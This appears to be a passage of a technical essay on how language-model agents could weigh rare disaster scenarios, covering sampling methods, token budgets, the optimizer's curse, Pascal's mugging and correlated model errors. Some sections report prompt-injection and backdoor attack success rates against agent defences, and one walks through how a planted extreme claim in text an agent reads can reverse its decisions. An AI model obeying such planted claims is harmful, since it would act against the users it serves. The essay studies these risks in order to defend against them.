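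Other methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs are also too slow for this purpose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. In one comparison on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) took 90 minutes, while two alternatives took 109 and 176 minutes.

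### Deciding where to look harder

A developer can at least find out in advance which situations to sample more. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) drew five responses to each of 5,694 prompts, then 150 more in a separate run. A prompt that causes a failure 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of showing no failures in five responses, but only about a 22 per cent chance of showing none in 150.

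Sampling more than five responses per prompt from Qwen 2.5 7B barely changed the overall share of unsafe responses, which went from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to measure the average, but far too few to find the prompts that could produce an unsafe response.

Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-response results to predict which apparently safe prompts were riskiest. Testing only the tenth it ranked riskiest would have found 25.4 per cent of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7 per cent for a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, compared with 10 per cent on average for a random tenth. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did nearly as well for Qwen.

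An agent could apply the same idea to the results of earlier tasks. If deletions in shared folders have caused trouble before, it could devote most of its scenarios to shared folders. The agent would need a record of past failures, though, and the ranking still missed about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures at that budget.

### Giving the worst of 200 draws more weight

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a working agent that considers rare outcomes before it acts. At each step, the system draws 200 candidate outputs for the action the agent is considering. It scores each one's risk using signs of danger, such as irreversible operations or private data going to an outside address, and a language model's assessment. It then averages the scores of roughly the riskiest 5 per cent.

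The agent starts with a risk budget of 20, and the risk of each step is subtracted from it. If the average risk of the worst candidates exceeds what remains, the system rejects the action and tries another. After several failed attempts, it gives a safe standard reply and stops. Pan and colleagues give more weight to worse candidates within the worst 5 per cent, but under their formula the very worst counts only about 5 per cent more than the mildest, so the measure is almost the same as conditional value at risk.

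The system draws candidates at their natural rate, so it over-weights bad outputs without over-sampling them. It has an 87 per cent chance of drawing an output with a probability of one in 100 at least once, but only an 18 per cent chance for an output with a probability of one in 1,000 and 2 per cent for one in 10,000. If the sample contains no disaster, the extra weight goes to the worst of the ordinary outputs. The system also uses the temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.95 from the "erase" example, which make rare outputs even harder to find.

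Even if a disastrous output appears among the candidates, it may have little effect. The worst 5 per cent contains 11 candidates, so one terrible output gets only about a tenth of the weight. The rule-based part of the cost cannot exceed about 121, so on that part alone, one such output would add at most about 11 to the average, which would not use up a fresh budget of 20. The system is better suited to actions that go badly at least a few per cent of the time.

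Pan and colleagues tested it mostly against attackers who plant instructions in a user's request (direct injection), in material the agent reads (indirect injection) or in its planning process (a backdoor). The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged across four models.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
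| Indirect injection | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| Backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with the defence as without it (63.6 and 61.8 per cent). On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the system cut successful attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8 to 1.4 per cent and hardly changed the agent's usefulness. GuardAgent, another defence, stopped almost as many attacks but reduced usefulness from 77 to 50 per cent. With GPT-4o, Pan and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 37 per cent of harmless cases, though this was the lowest rate among the methods they compared.

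The defence performed well, but these results are weak evidence about rare outcomes. Without a defence, about half or more of the attacks in the table succeeded, so most of the harmful behaviour was common enough to appear in a few draws.

The number of draws seemed to matter. With GPT-4o under direct injection, 68.5 per cent of attacks succeeded when the system drew one candidate, 55.2 per cent when it drew 100 and 40.4 per cent when it drew 200. When the system averaged all the candidates instead of only the worst, the benefit disappeared, and 78.9 per cent of direct attacks succeeded across the four models. But the average of all candidates is always lower than the average of the worst, so the system would reject fewer actions with the same risk budget. A fairer test would adjust the budget until both versions rejected the same number of harmless actions.

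When Pan and colleagues removed the weights within the worst 5 per cent, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 45.2 to 62.5 per cent. This is hard to explain, because their formula makes those weights nearly equal, so removing them should have made little difference.

The system took 2.34 times as long to run as an undefended agent, while the simple defences took 0.98 to 1.14 times as long. Computers can generate many short outputs in parallel, which may be why 200 draws added so little time. For an agent with a limit on total tokens, every draw would count against that limit. Such an agent might do better to draw fewer candidates, take more of them from a distribution that favours harmful outputs, and use weights to correct for the over-sampling, although Pan and colleagues did not try this.

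### Knowing how much budget is left

An agent can reserve tokens for imagining disasters only if it knows roughly how many the task itself will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could make this kind of estimate. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, searching for answers to questions, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each model doing a task without a limit, then replayed the run and stopped after every turn. At each stop, the model gave a range for how much more it would need or declared the task impossible.

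All five models were too optimistic on all four tasks, underestimating what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. The true figure fell inside the predicted range at most about half the time, and usually much less often. In software repair, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9 per cent of the problems, but its ranges contained the true figure only 30.3 per cent of the time. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at predicting whether they would succeed within the budget.

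They were also slow to detect failure. On runs that ended badly, the models still estimated a good chance of success after using 60 per cent of the budget, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth. Stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs, but reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Training made a smaller model much better at judging whether a task was possible, but its estimated ranges still contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time.

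An agent with this bias might plan to check for disasters at the end but run out of tokens first. It would be safer for the designer to set tokens aside for the check at the start.

### Spending it where it matters

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models think more about questions worth more points. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token budget per exam. Each question showed its point value, and the model could skip questions or answer them in any order. The table gives the average correlation between the tokens a model spent on a question and three features of the question.

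| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam questions in order until they ran out of tokens, with almost no regard for how many points each was worth. In the longest exams, the five open models that the researchers ran themselves seriously attempted only 40 per cent of the questions. When told to plan their budget, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not focus it on the questions worth the most points.

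If agents treat scenarios as these models treated exam questions, the order in which the scenarios are listed will matter more than their stakes. Listing outcomes from most to least likely would leave a one-in-a-thousand disaster until last, when there may be no tokens left. Putting the disaster first would use no extra tokens. Fan and colleagues tested open models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, so stronger models might ration their tokens better.

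In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion from a logic puzzle. The model has to work out which two of several variables determine a result. It can test every pair in turn, or go through the evidence and eliminate pairs as it goes. As the number of variables rose from three to 16, models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families tended to move from testing pairs to eliminating them. They did so less, or not at all, when the logical rule meant that each piece of evidence eliminated few pairs.

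Hu, Roshan and Varma conclude that resource rationality emerges when models reason at greater length, even without a reward for saving effort. But the models had no stated budget or competing tasks, and all answers were worth the same. Although the experiment shows that models adapt their method to the problem, it doesn't show that they would use scarce tokens on the outcomes with the most at stake.

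Software outside the model can help ration the budget. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for question-answering agents with limits on both tool calls and tokens. Before each step, the controller estimates how much it would help, per unit of budget, to search, break up the question or answer now. This estimate is a rough version of the value of computation. The controller improved results on average across four benchmarks, three models and four budget levels, and most of the gain came from penalising steps that used more of the budget as it ran down. A similar controller could compare the value of considering another disaster scenario with that of quickly checking the backup, if it had reasonable estimates of both.

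### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test directly whether a language-model agent makes better choices when it over-samples extreme scenarios with the same amount of computation. Angell and colleagues over-sample a model's outputs to measure them, not to choose an action. Pan and colleagues do choose actions, but they sample at the natural rate and use more computation than the defences they compare against.

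A direct test would put the agent in a simulated company where the experimenters know the true probabilities. Some jobs should resemble the server clean-up, where the risk of a rare disaster justifies refusing, and others should resemble the urgent repair, where the risk is worth taking. Using the same number of tokens each time, the agent could imagine typical outcomes, mostly disasters, or mostly disasters that it then weights by their probabilities. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* recommends a placebo comparison, which here could mean giving the agent notes of the same length that only repeat what it already knows. The score would have to be total utility, because an agent could avoid every disaster by refusing every job.

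## What happens when the extreme values are wrong or planted?

Utility-weighted sampling depends on the agent's own estimate of how good or bad each outcome would be. If the agent hugely overestimates the harm in one rare scenario, it will draw nearly all its samples from that scenario.

### One wrong score

Suppose an agent is about to archive a folder of old reports, and every outcome is really worth between −1 and 1. In one scenario, which has a probability of 0.001, a colleague gets an automatic notice about the move. This is harmless, but the agent scores it at −10⁶. Probability times size is 1,000 for the notice and at most 0.999 for everything else together, so the notice takes up at least

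$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+0.999} \approx 99.9\%$$

of the samples. After one sample, the agent will almost always refuse to archive the folder.

Correct importance weights don't help, because they correct the over-sampling but not the false score. If the other outcomes are all worth 1, archiving is really worth about 1. The agent over-samples the notice by a factor of about 1,000, and exact weights scale the notice's score down by the same factor, from −10⁶ to about −1,000. More samples only bring the estimate closer to −999.

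An agent that drew five representative samples would miss the notice 99.5 per cent of the time and archive the folder. It would need 693 samples for an even chance of coming across its own mistake. But it would avoid the mistake only by luck, because an agent that samples so few rare scenarios misses real disasters too. In the server clean-up, the real disaster's probability times its size is also 1,000, so the sampling rule gives it the same share of the samples as the harmless notice.

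The opposite mistake, scoring a real disaster close to zero, is harder to notice. Utility-weighted sampling will almost never draw that outcome, so the agent won't have a chance to reconsider the score.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about 2.

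The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than the original article stated. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Utility-weighted sampling also selects by size, but at both ends of the scale. Suppose many equally likely outcomes are all worth 0, and the agent's scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average size of the error is about 0.8 among representative samples and about 1.25 among utility-weighted ones. When the agent estimates an average, exact weights undo this selection because errors in opposite directions cancel, but they can't correct a single enormous error that has nothing to cancel it. If the agent then chooses the action with the highest estimate, it is subject to the optimizer's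 curse in its original form.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which pull it towards what was plausible beforehand. If true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, for example, every estimate should be halved. For a score of −10⁶, the adjustment depends on how often similar scores have been right, and an agent may have no record of that.

### How far do learned scores err on unusual inputs?

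The best evidence comes from reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers. They are often used to pick the highest-scoring answer from many generated ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. Each extra answer was another chance for the reward model to give a wrong answer the highest score.

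Small changes to the input can make a reward model less accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing some words with random ones cut a reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 65.7 per cent. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that minor changes that should not affect the ranking of answers sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model could score gibberish above good answers, although it gave random junk low scores. The worst errors may therefore be too rare to show up in a random test but easy to find by searching for high scores.

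The harm from wrong extreme scores depends on how the scoring errors are distributed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if errors follow a bell curve, choosing the top-scoring answer keeps working better as the number of answers grows. If very large errors are somewhat more common than under a bell curve, the benefit levels off, but the chosen answer stays better than a random one. If they are much more common, an extreme score eventually stops indicating quality, and the chosen answer is no better than a random one. If the errors are largest for the worst answers, the choice can end up worse than random even when the errors follow a bell curve. In tests on real answers, they found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

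The paper's main result assumes that true quality stays within fixed limits while the errors may not. With disasters, the true value can be extreme too. A score of −10⁶ is more likely to be an error than a real loss if the agent makes huge errors more often than it meets huge losses.

Planning programs have a similar weakness when they rely on a learned world model, which predicts what each action would lead to. *SAFER* (2026) notes that a search for the best plan tends to select plans that exploit the model's errors in situations it was not trained on. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when there are many possible plans, ranking some pair of them in the wrong order is essentially unavoidable. Good average accuracy does not rule the problem out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model passes the usual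 accuracy checks, yet none of the benefit it predicts for its top-ranked option is real.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores that are too high, since the programs were searching for the best answer or plan. An agent that simulates disasters also tends to select scores that are too low, and these studies did not measure how often those occur.

### Pascal's mugging

An extreme value can also come from someone else. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people. That number takes six characters in this notation but is too large to write out in ordinary digits. A common formal rule for assigning probabilities gives simpler hypotheses a higher probability, and a short description can name a vast number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried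 that an AI that followed this rule strictly would pay the stranger, even though a person would dismiss the threat.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this will happen at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Counting each happy day as 1, the offer is worth

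$$10^{-16} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99$$

and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Under utility-weighted sampling, the promised reward would make up 100/101, or about 99 per cent, of Pascal's samples, so imagining a single outcome would usually be enough to persuade him. With representative sampling he would imagine only losing the wallet, and would keep it. But someone who calculated the expected utility exactly would also pay, so anyone who thinks Pascal should refuse has to object to his utilities, his probabilities or the way he combines them, rather than to the sampling.

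### What the replies cost

**Bounded utility.** Suppose no outcome can be better than $B$ or worse than $-B$. With the same probability of 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal then refuses if $B$ is below 10¹⁶. Protecting an agent from its own mistakes requires a tighter limit, which would also hide real dangers. The agent with the folder of reports archives it only if $B$ is below about 1,000, because the notice has a probability of 0.001. The server agent correctly refuses the clean-up only if $B$ is above about a million, so no single limit works for both agents. An agent near its limit also sees little difference between a catastrophe and one a thousand times larger.

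Lieder and colleagues' model of human choice divides every value by the range of values in the situation, because the brain can represent only a limited range, and then adds random noise. Lieder and colleagues did not intend this scaling as a defence against false extremes, and it would be a poor one. Dividing every value by the same number doesn't change each outcome's share of the samples. One false score of −10⁶ would also shrink the ordinary outcomes to within about a millionth of zero, where even a little noise would hide the difference between good and bad.

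One defence is to assign lower probabilities to claims with higher stakes. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal tries this at first. He gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. The mugger gets round this by claiming powers that make any amount equally easy to deliver.

The reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise. If the chance that the mugger will deliver $N$ happy days is $c/N$, his offer is worth $c$ whatever he promises, and Pascal refuses as long as $c$ is less than 1. If the chance falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, the mugger can win by promising more. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a version of this reply called the leverage penalty, and records Yudkowsky's objection that it may penalise hypotheses that are likely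 enough to deserve attention. Under the $c/N$ rule, the same evidence gives a threat to a billion people no more weight than a threat to one. That would be a serious fault in an agent that runs a power grid, where the stakes are that large.

**Ignoring very small probabilities.** *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, argues that there may be a principled reason to ignore some probabilities, but describes the cut-off as still somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off of one in a billion would keep Pascal from handing over his wallet and still leave the server disaster under consideration. It would not exclude the harmless notice, which is far more likely than that.

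Which risks fall below the cut-off also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. A thousand separate ways to lose the data, each with a chance of one in 10 billion, all fall below it, although their combined chance is one in 10 million. Small risks also add up over time. An agent that ignores a risk of one in 2 billion and takes it 2 billion times has a 63 per cent chance of suffering the disaster at least once.

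Another reply is that the stranger is just as likely to reward Pascal for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel. But with 10¹⁸ happy days at stake, they have to cancel almost perfectly, because a difference in probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is worth a whole happy day. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This advice is close to Smith and Winkler's remedy, and it applies to the notice as well as to the mugger.

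### Extremes that someone plants

An agent that reads web pages, emails and shared documents takes in claims from people it has no reason to trust. In Pan and colleagues' tests, instructions planted in such material succeeded nearly half the time against agents without a defence. A planted extreme can also be a false statement about what an action would lead to, which a filter that looks for commands might miss.

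A false promise can also make an agent unlikely to sample a real danger. Suppose an action usually gains 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, so it is worth about −9. Someone plants a claim that the action might also gain 10⁶, and the agent gives this a probability of 0.001. The promised gain then makes up 98.9 per cent of the utility-weighted samples and the real loss only 1 per cent, so an agent that draws one sample goes ahead 99 per cent of the time. A false threat could similarly stop an agent from doing useful work. If the probability the agent assigns does not depend on the size of the claim, whoever writes the text can reverse almost any decision by claiming a large enough gain or loss.

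A designer could let outside text suggest scenarios but take the scenarios' values only from a trusted source, such as a scale the user has approved. The agent might then undervalue a genuine warning, such as a note that says a folder holds the only copy of something, so it would have to check whether the note is true.

People face a similar problem in what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim spreads because people keep hearing it, which makes it easier to recall and so more believable. Some people repeat it because they believe it, and others to fit in. Activists, companies or journalists may push it on purpose. In a 1985 poll, for example, 60 per cent of American parents said they worried that strangers were poisoning Halloween sweets. The sociologist Joel Best searched newspapers back to 1958 and found fewer than 90 cases that might have been real tampering,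 and no confirmed case of a stranger killing a child this way.

But a strong reaction to a rare danger can accurately reflect how bad people think it is. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that policy should respect the public's views about risk. If people really think it worse to die in a shark attack than by lightning, an agent acting for them should count the shark death as worse, even though lightning kills far more people.

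### One model, one error

People don't all misjudge the same dangers. Pachur found that their estimates depend partly on cases among the people they know, and those cases differ from person to person. Copies of one AI model have the same parameters, so they will tend to make the same mistake when given the same input.

Suppose 1,000 offices each have a folder to archive, and there is a 1 per cent chance that whoever handles it will wrongly see the notice as a disaster. If 1,000 people judge independently, about ten folders will not be archived. If every office uses a copy of the same model, there is a 99 per cent chance that all the folders are archived and a 1 per cent chance that none are. The expected number of failures is the same, but they happen together. An attacker who finds a false claim that fools one copy can also use it on the others, but the developer can repair every copy with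 one correction.

Asking several copies to vote removes random variation but not a shared error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth when the correlation between their biases is $\rho$:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Twelve judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.75 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9 they are worth about 1.1, and twelve identical copies are worth one. The panel's answers also vary less than a single judge's, so the panel can look more reliable while remaining almost as biased.

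Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions that each had three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected by chance. For two closely related Llama models the figure was 97 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

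Some of this agreement may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than expected just because they find the same questions hard. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only cases where both models were wrong, but some questions may have one especially tempting wrong answer that people might choose too.

### Caps and second checks

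A designer could limit how many samples any one extreme scenario may take. Suppose the limit is five out of 20. In the example with the planted promise, the agent would draw the promised gain five times and divide the other 15 samples among the remaining outcomes in the usual way. About 14 of those would go to the real loss, so the agent would almost certainly consider the danger that the promise had hidden.

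Whether the agent chooses correctly depends on how it uses the samples. If it weights them correctly, the false gain still adds about 1,000 to the estimate, and the agent goes ahead. If it counts one vote per sample, it gets about 14 votes against and six in favour, so it refuses. Its mistake about the notice would not sway it either, because that could get at most five of the 20 votes. But a cap on votes, like a limit on utility, weakens true alarms as well as false ones. The real disaster in the server clean-up would also get only five votes, so the agent would run the clean-up.

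Checking an extreme score again can help an agent tell a real disaster from a mistake. Suppose one scenario in 10,000 is a real disaster worth −10⁶. The agent scores every real disaster correctly, but it also gives that score by mistake to one harmless scenario in 100. Only about 1 per cent of its extreme scores are correct, so a scenario with that score is worth about −10,000 on average. If the scenario has a probability of 0.001, it still lowers the action's expected utility by about 10. An agent that could gain 1 from archiving the folder should therefore refuse, even after allowing for its errors.

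Now suppose the agent can run a check on the scenario that exposes 99 per cent of the false scores and never dismisses a real disaster. It can then safely archive the folder 98 per cent of the time, which raises the expected utility from 0 to about 0.98. If the check also wrongly dismissed one real disaster in 100, the expected utility would still be about 0.88. Utility-weighted sampling makes it easy to choose which scores to check, because the ones that most need checking keep coming up.

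These figures hold only if the check doesn't repeat the original mistake. Another copy of the same model might well repeat it, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a different company's model is less independent than it seems. It would be safer for the agent to seek another kind of evidence, for example by checking whether the backup exists or asking the user how much the files matter.

As an automatic check on answers, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to recognise typical answers, then lowered the reward model's score for any answer that the network did not recognise as typical. With this check, accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell only from 82.6 to 81.1 per cent as the number of answers grew. On the harder problems it still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent, and ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked better. *Back on Track* (2026)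 reports that, in planning with a world model, keeping the search close to familiar actions reduces the exploitation of the model's errors but doesn't eliminate it.

These methods are harder to apply to disasters. Lowering the score of anything unfamiliar guards against outcomes wrongly scored as very good, but it makes false disasters look even worse. Pulling unfamiliar scores towards zero would make false disasters look less severe, but it would do the same to real ones the agent has never seen before. Neither change would help with a disaster the agent wrongly scores as harmless, because the agent would seldom check it. For those, the designer could give the agent a fixed list of known dangers to consider, whatever their scores.
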